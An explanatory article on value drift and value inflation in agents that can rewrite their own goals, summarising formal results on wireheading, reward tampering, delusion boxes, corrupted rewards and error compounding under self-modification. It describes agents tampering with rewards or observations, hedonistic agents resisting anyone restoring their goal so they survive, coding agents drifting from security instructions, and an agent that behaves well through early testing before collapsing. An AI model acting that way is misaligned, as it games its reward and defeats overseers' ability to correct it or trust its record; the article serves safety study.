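# Value drift and value inflation in agents that can rewrite their own goals

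## What it means for an agent to rewrite what it values

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a robot vacuum cleaner or a person. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome or history a number for how good it is for the agent. In most of the theory, that function is fixed, but an agent that can modify itself can change it, along with its later policy, its instructions or its weights (the learned numbers that determine what a neural network does). This makes two failures possible. In value inflation, the agent assigns higher values to outcomes that have not improved. In value drift, the agent's goals change gradually, without anyone having decided on the overall change.

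Some AI systems already have values that can be rewritten. In training, a language model may assign the grades that serve as its own reward, as in the experiments in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). Rewritable values also exist in the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) let some of their agents revise these files in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. Programs that improve their own code have rewritable values too, and some can even edit the procedure that produces the next edit.

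### The loop, the discount and the ceiling

In the standard model, the agent takes an action at each time step, the environment returns an observation, and both are added to the history of actions and observations so far. The agent's policy is the rule that picks the next action from that history. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), the utility function takes the history at each step and returns a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, is a special case where the observation includes a reward and the utility is the latest reward.

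Later utility counts for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies utility once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a utility of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after. The value function is the total the agent expects from now on:

V = expected value of (u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …)

The agent picks the actions that maximize V. No single step can bring more than 1, so V can be no larger than the total S it would reach if every step brought exactly 1. The steps after the first add up to the same total discounted once, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). This upper limit is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

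Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by splitting every action into a move in the world and a choice of the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. An agent can keep its utility function by choosing it again at each step. Their example of an agent that changes its function is a chess player that works through a text interface and earns reward for winning. Because of a bug, the interface accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with a constant one that always returns 1, which gives the agent the maximum value without winning a game. They prove that no policy does better than adopting this constant function if the agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then.

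### Four things that are easy to confuse

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid world that illustrates the difference between changing a utility function and changing its inputs. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its designers want only the diamonds in a goal area. In one version, two floor tiles hold the numbers by which the reward program multiplies the count of rocks and the count of diamonds. Stepping on a tile flips its number between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. It sees the rocks accurately but has changed the rule that scores them.

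In another version, the rule stays as the designers wrote it, but the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent sees four tiles at a time, and it gets the highest reward by putting a fake diamond on each of them and then walking to the goal area, where the correct rule is applied to false evidence.

Ring and Orseau described this second possibility in general form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own observations. Part of each action is a small program for the box to run, and at the start the box passes everything through unchanged. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it. The agent that seeks reward programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. The one with a fixed goal feeds itself the shortest string of observations that counts as success,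 and the one that tries to predict its observations feeds itself something predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has programmed itself.

The reward seeker need not be certain that it has such a box to prefer using it. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Abstaining is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that a world without a box would give the full reward of 1. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward when P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. Ring and Orseau present such results as arguments, and only some of them as proofs, but this one can be checked by hand.

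Wireheading is the usual name for this conduct, but the literature does not agree on what it covers. The 2016 paper on self-modification applies the word to subverting evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and excludes changes to the agent itself. The reward-tampering paper notes that the word is used for tampering with the reward program, and compares this to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre and forgot to eat. In the broad sense, wireheading means raising a reward signal by interfering with how it is produced or observed instead of doing the task.

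Ordinary reward hacking does not require the agent to interfere with its reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, while it lost every race. The score counter worked, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a stand-in reward as unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They show that when all policies are considered, including those that choose at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, leaving aside pairs that rank all policies in the same order. A constant reward can't be hacked because no change of policy raises it, but for the same reason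 it gives the agent no guidance.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, but gives a good practical reason to distinguish it from other cases. A better-specified reward would fix the boat's behavior, but it doesn't help when the agent controls the channel that delivers the reward.

Drift also differs in that it may involve no single identifiable step. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes it as an agent's tendency to stray progressively from its original objective, and adds that agents more often stray by omission. For example, a trading agent is told to return to a carbon-neutral goal but doesn't sell the polluting stocks it already holds. Drift doesn't require new weights either. *Agent Drift* (2026) traces it to the text that accumulates as language models work and read their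 own output, which amounts to implicit self-modification.

Such drift can still have a direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), three models were far more likely to abandon instructions that conflicted with security or privacy than instructions that served them, and violations tended to rise as the context grew. The tests covered only three pairs of values. A language model also has no written utility function to inspect, so a broken instruction might mean that the model's goal changed or only that it lost track of the instruction.

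Inflation and drift can occur separately. An agent could slide from collecting diamonds to collecting rocks while its average score stays level, which is drift without inflation. The chess player inflates its values with one deliberate command, with no gradual drift. A long series of revisions, each setting values slightly too high, would be both.

### When a high score for everything does harm

Rating everything highly is not obviously a fault, because the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares changing the utility scale to converting Celsius into Fahrenheit. LessWrong's entry *utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns utilities to no ice cream, vanilla and chocolate. Doubling all three utilities, or adding 5 to each, does not change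 the agent's choices, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities.

An agent assigns a utility of 0.2 to a failed job and 0.7 to a finished one. A careful plan finishes the job 80% of the time and a hasty one 60%, so their expected utilities are 0.60 and 0.50. Halving both outcome utilities reduces these to 0.30 and 0.25, so the careful plan still scores higher. Now suppose the agent can raise its utilities by 0.3 at a time, up to a maximum of 1.

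| Revision | Failed job | Finished job | Gap | Careful plan | Hasty plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| First | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Third | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first revision is harmless. At the second, the value of the finished job is already at the top of the scale, so only the value of the failed job rises. The agent still prefers the careful plan, but by only 0.04 instead of 0.10. If care also takes effort worth a fixed 0.05, the agent now switches to the hasty plan, well before all outcomes reach the top of the scale. After the third revision, if care takes no extra effort, the agent has no reason to prefer either plan or to avoid any other way of failing.

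An even rise in values does damage because the ceiling shrinks the differences between them. Removing the ceiling would not fully solve the problem, because an agent that raised only the value it places on failures would close the gap between failures and successes on any scale.

Adding a constant to every utility can also change what an agent does when the agent can affect how long it goes on collecting utility. If each further step brings a bonus and stopping brings nothing, the bonus is a reason to keep going. An agent that scores everything at 1 may therefore still act, because if being switched off counts as 0, it scores continuing above stopping. Ring and Orseau reach a similar result for their reward seeker when the environment can overwrite its code. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to keep its own program intact.

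### Why the agent's own score cannot reveal the failure

With a constant utility function and γ = 0.99, the agent's value is 100 whether it succeeds or fails. Because the value is the same either way, someone who thought the odds of success were even before seeing it should still think so afterwards. The same is true of the agent itself if it consults only that value.

Partial inflation is harder to spot because the higher score, viewed alone, looks like progress. Between the first two rows of the table, the careful plan's score rises from 0.60 to 0.90, but the plan still finishes four jobs in five. Distinguishing better outcomes from more generous scoring requires a fixed scale. Everitt and colleagues use one in their 2016 paper, where they define performance by applying the agent's initial utility function to what actually happens. They explicitly assume that this function captured what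 the designers wanted. A stored copy of the function can serve as the fixed scale only if the agent cannot edit it.

The 2017 paper on corrupted rewards contains a theorem about a related case, in which the fault lies in the reward that the agent observes. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. The robot cannot work out from its rewards alone that this reading is false, since the shower could be good and the reading for baking cakes could be the faulty one. For any world with a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state and a fault that distorts it, there is a mirror world in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x and a different fault exactly offsets the swap. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to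 1 per step, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. No policy can therefore bring its worst-case shortfall below half that of the worst policy.

The theorem allows every conceivable fault, but Everitt and colleagues recover some guarantees by allowing fewer. All their positive results assume a limit on how many states can give false readings, and some states, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, may be known to give accurate ones. This information has to come from somewhere other than the suspect signal. One possible source is an outside measure, meaning a test of performance that the agent being tested cannot change.

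In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for the task, the agents earned a satisfaction reward of at most 0.75 per episode for relieving three simulated needs. Some agents also had an action that reset their needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Agents that use the reset earn the satisfaction reward whether or not they pick up the key, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of success. The collapse is clear only because Metoyer counted solved puzzles using the environment's own reward, which the reset could not change.

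The reward favoured solving the puzzle over giving up. Metoyer checked 200 sampled layouts after the experiments, and each had a route that solved the puzzle and earned more than any failure could. The best routes found with the reset available used it once or twice and still reached the goal. The learning algorithm failed to find these routes. A proof about what an ideal agent would choose may therefore be a poor forecast of what a trained one will do, in either direction.

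## The proof that some agents will value everything equally

A pacifist has a reason to refuse a pill that would make them want to kill, because taking it would lead to deaths, which they object to now. How much they would enjoy killing afterwards is irrelevant. Several writers used this kind of reasoning to argue that an intelligent agent will not change its own goals. Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument in a 2016 paper and found that it holds for only one of the three agent designs they considered.

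### The argument for leaving goals alone

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) responded to people who claimed that any sufficiently clever AI would end up maximising its own pleasure. In the strongest version of their claim, whatever piece of code registers success becomes the system's real goal, so a mind that keeps a counter of achieved goals would devote itself to making the counter as large as possible. Yudkowsky replied that this reasoning has no natural stopping place, because if the counter can replace the goal, then the mind's belief about the counter can replace the counter. His main reply, though, was that an AI judges possible futures by its current goals. If it pictures a future in which its goal system has broken down and floods it with pleasure, it will judge that future a failure.

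Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to a much smaller case of inflation. Suppose an AI stores a subgoal in memory with an estimated 90% chance of serving some larger goal. Raising the stored figure to 100% would make the AI spend more time and resources on the subgoal and less on its other goals. An AI that looks far enough ahead to see this has no reason to make the edit. For an AI that can't look that far ahead, he recommended banning all changes to the goal system.

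In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) turned the argument into a rule for a hypothetical program. A Gödel machine runs a problem solver alongside a search for proofs. It may rewrite any of its code, including the proof search, once it has proved that rewriting now brings more utility than carrying on. Carrying on includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not automatically accept the first improvement it finds. It can change even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. The machine must therefore pass up every improvement whose value it cannot prove.

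Omohundro (2007) generalized the claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and will protect the systems that measure their utility from corruption. He called such tendencies drives because they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them, but he allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions. In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that when an agent changes its own software, it changes its entire future.

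In all three writers' accounts, the agent judges a proposed change by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues asked what happens when an agent's design does not guarantee that it will do so.

### What the model assumes

As in the chess example, each action in their model also determines the agent's next utility function. At each step the agent takes the best action according to its current utility function, so its policy follows from its utility function.

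A companion model lets the agent choose its next policy directly. The two models are almost interchangeable, because an agent can bring about any policy by adopting a utility function that returns 1 when its latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in either model. A program that plays better chess after a thousand games may have followed the same rule throughout, with its whole history of games as the input.

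The agent can make any modification at any time. Everitt and colleagues deliberately give it more freedom than any real system has, because if an agent with unlimited opportunities to change its goals declines them all, a more limited agent should be no more likely to change its own.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that utility functions do not depend on self-modifications, so the agent can't lose utility just for changing itself. A built-in penalty would have been an easy way to make the agent safe, but some self-modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that reaches the same decisions faster, and it would be hard to write a penalty that exempts only the useful ones. They restrict the agent's beliefs in the same way, so it expects the same observations from the world however it has changed its goals. They call this mainly a technical assumption, but it excludes every case in which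 other people treat an agent differently because of what it wants.

### Three ways to score the same future

Let u be the agent's current utility function and u′ the one it is about to adopt. Let π be its current policy and π′ the policy that u′ will produce. After the agent acts and receives an observation, the history is h′. V(h′, π) is the value of carrying on from h′ under policy π, and Q is the value of the action. The three designs then differ only in where the prime marks fall:

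- Hedonistic agent: Q = expected value of [u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant agent: Q = expected value of [u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Realistic agent: Q = expected value of [u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)]

The hedonistic agent scores the current step by the function it has just chosen, and each later step by the function it has chosen by then. The ignorant agent uses its current function throughout, but forecasts the future as if it would keep following its current policy, even after a modification that replaces that policy. The realistic agent also uses its current function throughout, but forecasts what its modified self will do.

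Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the chess agent earns 0.5 utility per step by playing well. Keeping its goal is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 to any of the three agents. Suppose it can also make one more good move while setting its utility function to "return 1". It plays carelessly from then on, which would earn only 0.1 per step under the original function.

The hedonistic agent counts 1 for every step, starting with this one, so it values the rewrite at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for the good move and 0.1 for each step of careless play after it. Those later steps add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is discounted once because they start one step later, so it values the rewrite at 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The ignorant agent values the rewrite at 5 because it expects the good play to continue and doesn't foresee that the rewrite will end it.

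| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite | Choice | Main risk named by Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either | Damages itself |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps the goal | Resists correction |

Measured by the original function, the rewrite leads to a performance of 1.4 whichever agent makes it. Only the realistic agent's forecast is right.

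The agents keep these preferences even when the two options are much closer in value. If play after the rewrite earned p per step, the realistic agent would value the rewrite at 0.5 + 9p, which reaches 5 only when p is 0.5. At 0.49 the value is 4.91, and the agent refuses. A hedonistic agent already playing almost perfectly, at 0.99 per step, would value its present goal at 9.9 and still prefer the rewrite, which it values at 10.

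### Hedonistic agents adopt the constant function

Everitt and colleagues prove the result for hedonistic agents in Theorem 14. No policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). If a policy chooses, at every step, the constant function that returns 1, then every later history scores 1. The policy therefore reaches the maximum whatever the world does and whatever moves the agent makes, so the agent gains nothing by playing chess well.

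The hedonistic formula forecasts later actions with the old policy π, but Everitt and colleagues note that the result holds even if the agent correctly foresees how the rewrite will change its behaviour. The chess agent could know that it will lose every game for the rest of its existence and still value the rewrite at 10, because the new utility function returns 1 for those losses.

The inflation happens only if the agent can rewrite its utility function. A hedonistic agent that could rewrite its policy but not its utility function would keep scoring the future by its original goal.

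The theorem shows that adopting the constant function is optimal, but other policies can be equally good. If honest play already earned 1 at every step, the agent would have no reason to prefer the rewrite. Other functions can also reach the maximum. An agent that intends to resign every game could do just as well by adopting a function that returns 1 for resigning and 0 for anything else. A hedonistic agent could therefore end up with a definite and peculiar goal, chosen because it was certain to be satisfied, instead of becoming indifferent to everything.

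The agent's behavior after the rewrite is also an open question. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent cares only about surviving so that it can keep receiving maximum utility, which could make it hard to stop. In the chess example, its only remaining task is to make sure that nobody changes the utility function back. In milder cases, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues do not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

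"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" associates the hedonistic design with reinforcement learning, where agents optimise utility at every time step. But learning from rewards is not enough to make an agent hedonistic. In the paper's chess example, the same agent with the same reward for winning rejects the "return 1" command if it uses the realistic value function.

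### Ignorant agents have no preference

To prove that ignorant agents are indifferent, Everitt and colleagues compare two policies that differ in a single choice of modification. In both cases, the ignorant agent forecasts its future under its current policy. Observations do not depend on modifications, so the two forecasts are identical, and the agent scores both with the same utility function. The two policies therefore have the same value (Theorem 15), so an optimal ignorant agent may or may not modify itself at any step, depending on how it breaks ties.

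The danger for such an agent is closer to an accident, since it has no particular attraction to the constant function. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its later policy, though nobody would call this reprogramming. If the rover's planning considers only the collision's effects on the rock and the wheels, it omits the most important consequence, which is the change in policy.

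Designers are likely to produce ignorant agents if they assume, as is usual, that an agent acts on a separate world and its actions never affect the agent itself. An agent could know that it can modify itself and still plan with the ignorant formula, so a correct model of the world is not a complete safeguard. An optimal ignorant agent can do arbitrarily badly as measured by its original utility function, as a hedonistic one can.

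### Realistic agents make only harmless changes

Realistic agents perform well partly by definition. The realistic value of a policy is the total utility, measured by the original utility function, that the agent can expect from what it will actually do. Everitt and colleagues define performance as this same quantity, and call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological". The proof still has to show that nothing goes wrong after the agent hands control to a new policy, which can hand it to another, and so on indefinitely.

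Theorem 16 rules this out by induction. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at some later step also acts optimally by the original utility function, but the agent is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after one particular observation. The agent could instead take the same action and hand control to the original policy. Both options give the same utility at this step and the same probability of each observation. After that particular observation, the suboptimal successor is worth strictly less than the original policy, and after any other observation it is worth no more. Because the model gives every observation a probability above zero, the suboptimal successor has a lower expected value, and an optimal policy would not choose it. Every successor the agent chooses must therefore act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

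The argument works for any loss, however small. For example, a successor might play as well as the original except after an opening that occurs once in a thousand games, when its future value drops from 5 to 1. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.0036. A perfect maximiser rejects this successor, but an agent whose estimates are off by 0.01 could easily accept it.

A realistic agent may still modify itself. It can switch to a faster program that chooses equally good moves, and if several options tie, it can take any of them. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor may respond terribly in positions the agent would never enter. Everitt and colleagues say this should never affect what the agent does, though it would matter if a fault or an outsider put the agent in such a position.

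An agent with infinitely many modifications to choose from might have no best option, just as there is no largest number below 1. The proof avoids this problem by starting with an agent that cannot modify itself, which earlier work had shown to have a best policy. Adding the instruction "and keep this policy" to each action in that policy gives a best policy for the self-modifying agent.

### What the proof adds to Hibbard's

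Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a version of the goal-preservation argument. He was designing agents that would not deceive themselves with false observations, and his Proposition 4 states that such an agent will not get around this design by rewriting its utility function.

Hibbard's agent, like the one in the later model, chooses an action and a successor policy together and scores both by its present utility function. Suppose that after some history another policy were strictly better than the agent's own. Then it would still be strictly better after at least one observation. Both policies receive the same utility at that point, so the other policy could only be better because of the action and successor it would choose next. But Hibbard defines the agent as always choosing the best available pair of action and successor, so no other policy can be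 better in this way.

The proof assumes that the discount factor stays constant, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. He also points out that the agent can still learn, because it improves its predictions by looking back over its history but judges a new utility function or discount factor by looking forward.

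Whether the ignorant agent looks safe depends on the assumption about strict improvement. In the chess example it values both options at 5, so if it changes itself only for a strict gain, it keeps its goal and looks as safe as the realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues observe that Hibbard's statement also holds for ignorant agents. The statement shows that one optimal policy never modifies itself, but it does not cover the other policies that tie with it. Theorem 16 does not rely on the assumption and covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent. This kind of result is more useful for safety because it excludes bad outcomes instead of showing that a good one is available.

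A tie-breaking rule would be a weak safeguard for an ignorant agent in any case. To prefer the option that leaves it unmodified, an agent has to know which of its actions would modify it, and the rover that drives into a rock doesn't know that the collision will do so.

Schmidhuber left open how a Gödel machine should treat ties. In the main version, a rewrite must be provably better than carrying on without it. In an alternative version, the machine need only prove that the rewrite will not make things worse. If the machine's proofs correctly describe how a rewrite will change its behaviour, the looser rule still blocks harmful rewrites, for much the same reason that a realistic agent can break ties freely.

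### Would an agent pick the function that pays most?

Some people suppose instead that a fully self-aware agent, able to read its own code in every detail, would compare the possible utility functions and adopt the one that gave it the most utility. On this view, humans don't do this partly because we can't inspect or edit ourselves well enough, and partly because we happen to want to keep our values, which a machine might not.

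Consider an agent that values only paperclips. If it keeps this goal, it will make 1,000 of them. If it switches to valuing stored energy, it will make 10 paperclips and store 5,000 megajoules. Its current utility function gives these futures scores of 1,000 and 10, so it should keep its goal. It would favour the switch only if it scored each future by the utility function it would have then, which gives 1,000 for keeping the goal and 5,000 for switching. An agent that scores futures this way is hedonistic by definition, so the objection assumes the agent is already hedonistic instead of showing that it would become so.

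The comparison is also poorly defined. If the new function counted gigajoules, it would return 5 instead of 5,000 and the switch would look like a loss, although the outcome would be the same. Limiting every function to values between 0 and 1, as the formal model does, removes that difficulty. But then the agent knows before it starts looking that no function can score higher than one that always returns 1, so what the functions measure would play no part in the choice.

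Knowing its own code helps an agent forecast what it will do after a change, but the hedonistic result holds even if its forecasts are perfect. Foresight leads an agent to preserve its goals only if it also scores what it foresees by its current utility function.

An agent also does not need a separate wish never to change its goals. In the formal model, no utility function can contain such a wish, because utility functions do not depend on modifications. The realistic agent still keeps its goal, because changing it would lead to fewer wins at chess.

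A utility function in this model takes the whole history as its input, so it can stay the same even when a person abandons a goal. For example, one fixed function can place a high value on building a career at thirty and none at seventy.

The objection does describe a possible machine. A programmer could tell an agent to maximise a particular function, or to maximise whatever function is stored at a certain place in memory. Both instructions produce the same behaviour until the agent finds out that it can write to that place. The second agent then has a strong reason to store "return 1" there. The theorems show what each design would do, but someone still has to find out which design a given system has.

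### What the theorems leave out

Theorem 16 protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. The chess agent's original function returns the latest reward. Suppose a second bug lets the agent make the chess program report a reward of 1 at every step, win or lose. A realistic agent values this at 10 by its current function, compared with 5 for honest play. It would turn down the "return 1" command and exploit the second bug. Everitt and colleagues state that their result does not cover this case.

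The Gödel machine has the same gap. It can rewrite itself only if it proves that the change is better by its old utility function. That function is typically the expected sum of future reward inputs, so a proof that a rewrite would secure those inputs forever would meet the requirement. Schmidhuber notes that in certain environments, which he calls uninteresting, the best policy is to repeat one action that stimulates a pleasure centre. A Gödel machine there might delete most of its own software, including the search for proofs.

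Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations. In one of his two toy examples, the environment contains something like a switch, which keeps its setting for four steps and then resets at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next setting. If it watches the switch, it can predict three settings out of four and guess the other, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5, so it has a reason to keep its observations accurate. Hibbard acknowledges that this is an example and not a general proof. The result also depends on uncertainty, because an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would lose nothing by ceasing to observe it.

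Preserving the original utility function is good only if the function is good, because a realistic agent will also protect any mistake the designers made in it. It may also remove useful features of its own design. Many learning programs sometimes try unfamiliar actions, because otherwise they can get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. These experiments usually lower expected utility by the agent's current estimates, so Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

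Finally, the agent in the model knows what each modification will do, because the action specifies the new utility function or policy. A real agent would have to learn which of its actions alter it and how. Everitt and colleagues call this an important next step for the theory.

Suppose the agent in the chess example is considering a patch to its own code. If the patch works as advertised, later play will earn 0.6 per step. If it is faulty, later play will earn 0.1. When the agent gives the patch a probability q of working, its value is 0.5 + 0.9 × (6q + 1 − q), or 1.4 + 4.5q. This exceeds the 5 from leaving the code alone whenever q is above 0.8. An agent that is 90% confident values the patch at 5.45 and installs it. If the patch turns out to be faulty, the agent's performance is 1.4, the same as after the "return 1" command, even though the agent followed the realistic rule throughout.

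## How small errors add up when an agent keeps rewriting itself

Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for realistic agents assumes that the agent always picks the best option open to it, which no real system does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model of self-modification but made the agent slightly imperfect. They found that rewriting itself makes things no worse if the agent reasons perfectly from slightly wrong information, but that the loss it can cause may grow exponentially if its choices themselves are slightly off.

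### Four imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues define four agents. The near-optimiser has the right information, but the option it picks may have an expected value up to ε below the best one. The other three always pick the option they judge best. One has a utility function that may differ from the correct one by up to ε after any history. Another may be wrong by up to ε about the probability of any set of next observations. Tětek and colleagues call this agent ignorant, but unlike the ignorant agent in Everitt and colleagues' paper, it foresees the effects of self-modification. The last is too impatient, with a discount factor γ below the correct one, γ*.

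The loss at step t is the best value still attainable from that step on, minus the value that the policy in charge at that step will get. Tětek and colleagues discount both values from step t, so a disaster at step 67 counts in full for anyone present at that step.

### How a loss of 0.01 becomes a loss of 10

Suppose the near-optimiser's first choice starts a chain of successors, and the policy in charge at step t will lose an expected value of δ, counted from that step. Seen from step 1, the loss is t − 1 steps away, so it has shrunk to γ^(t−1)δ. The first choice can cost at most ε altogether. Therefore γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, which gives

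δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1)

An agent also can't lose more than the total value available to it, so the limit is the smaller of this figure and 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0, the limit is zero at every step, which is essentially Everitt and colleagues' result for realistic agents.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit on lost value is 0.01 at step 1. It doubles about every six and a half steps, reaching 1.9 at step 51 and the maximum value of 10 by step 67, so an agent that starts within 0.1% of the maximum can end up with nothing.

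Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. Each of the first 66 policies takes the action with reward 1 and appoints the next policy. The 67th policy and all its successors take the action with reward 0. The loss from step 67 on is 10, but discounted back to step 1 it is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. That is under 0.01, so the first policy still counts as a near-optimiser. Anyone who tested the agent during its first 66 steps would see it take the better action every time.

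In this example, the agent makes one enormous error rather than many small ones that add up. Discounting makes the error look small in advance. By step 60, the current policy is seven steps from the collapse and faces a loss of 4.8, so it is far from optimal. The theorem permits this because it requires only the first choice to be within ε of the best.

The limit also applies only to the average loss. A successor might never earn anything again if it makes a one-in-a-thousand observation at the first step, like the chess successor that goes wrong only after one rare opening. The expected loss is only 0.009, so a near-optimiser may accept this successor, but in one run out of a thousand the agent has failed completely by step 2.

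### Errors that stay the same size

An agent whose utility function is off by at most ε can misjudge the value of any policy by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. At worst, it rates a poor policy 0.1 too high and the best one 0.1 too low, so it can pick a policy worth 0.2 less than the best, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in general. For example, if one action is worth 1 per step and another 0.98, the agent might value both at 0.99. It may then take the worse action forever, losing 0.02 each time.

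This limit is the same at every step. The agent perfectly optimises a slightly wrong function, so it appoints only successors that score equally well on it. They inherit the error but don't enlarge it. But random errors don't cancel out. In an example where each utility is randomly 0.01 too high or too low, Tětek and colleagues find an expected loss of 0.05, a quarter of the worst case.

Wrong beliefs can cause larger losses, because errors compound within a single forecast. If each step's probabilities may be off by up to 0.01, a forecast 50 steps ahead may be off by up to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.4. The loss is then at most about 1.65, but this limit also stays constant as the agent ages.

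| Worst-case loss out of 10 | Step 1 | Step 51 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly suboptimal choice | 0.01 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utility | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

At first, the near-optimiser has by far the best guarantee of the three agents. At step 30 its guarantee becomes weaker than that of the agent with wrong utility, and at step 50 weaker than that of the agent with wrong beliefs.

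A constant limit on the loss can still be large. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99, but an impatient agent uses 0.9. It can have a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever after. It values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. Under the correct factor, the options are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent gives up about 86. An equally impatient agent that couldn't modify itself would give up just as much. Tětek and colleagues' result therefore identifies which errors self-modification makes worse, but it doesn't rank errors by how much they matter.

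### What the worst case predicts

Tětek and colleagues say that not every near-optimiser will do this badly. The definition allows bad successors without making the agent favour them. The model can't tell us how likely a collapse is, because it specifies only the largest error allowed, not how often the agent makes errors of each size. An agent aware of its own fallibility might also be more reluctant to modify itself, though its reasoning about that would be fallible too.

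Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent that can't modify itself remains a near-optimiser at every step, so its loss from suboptimal choice stays at ε forever. Being unable to self-modify doesn't guarantee this. A policy takes the whole history as its input, so a fixed policy could also choose well for 66 steps and then stop optimising. Self-modification is only one way an agent could lose competence, though probably the most obvious one.

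The exponential growth comes from discounting. With ε still at 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.5 can lose everything by step 9, while one with γ = 0.99 can't do so until step 918. For someone who discounts later steps at exactly the agent's rate, the total loss never exceeds 0.01. Discounting becomes a problem when designers care about the distant future but have given the agent a discount factor for convenience, perhaps because planning further ahead takes too much computation.

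The upper limit also holds for agents that have less freedom to modify themselves than the model allows, but an agent that can edit only a few of its instructions may be unable to reach the disastrous successor. Tětek and colleagues suspect that, over a long enough time, a limited ability to self-modify could amount to a nearly unlimited one.

Finally, nobody in the model ever corrects the agent. If its designers reinstalled the original decision procedure every 20 steps, and the procedure was again within 0.01 of the best each time, the limit would never rise above 0.01/0.9¹⁹, or about 0.074.

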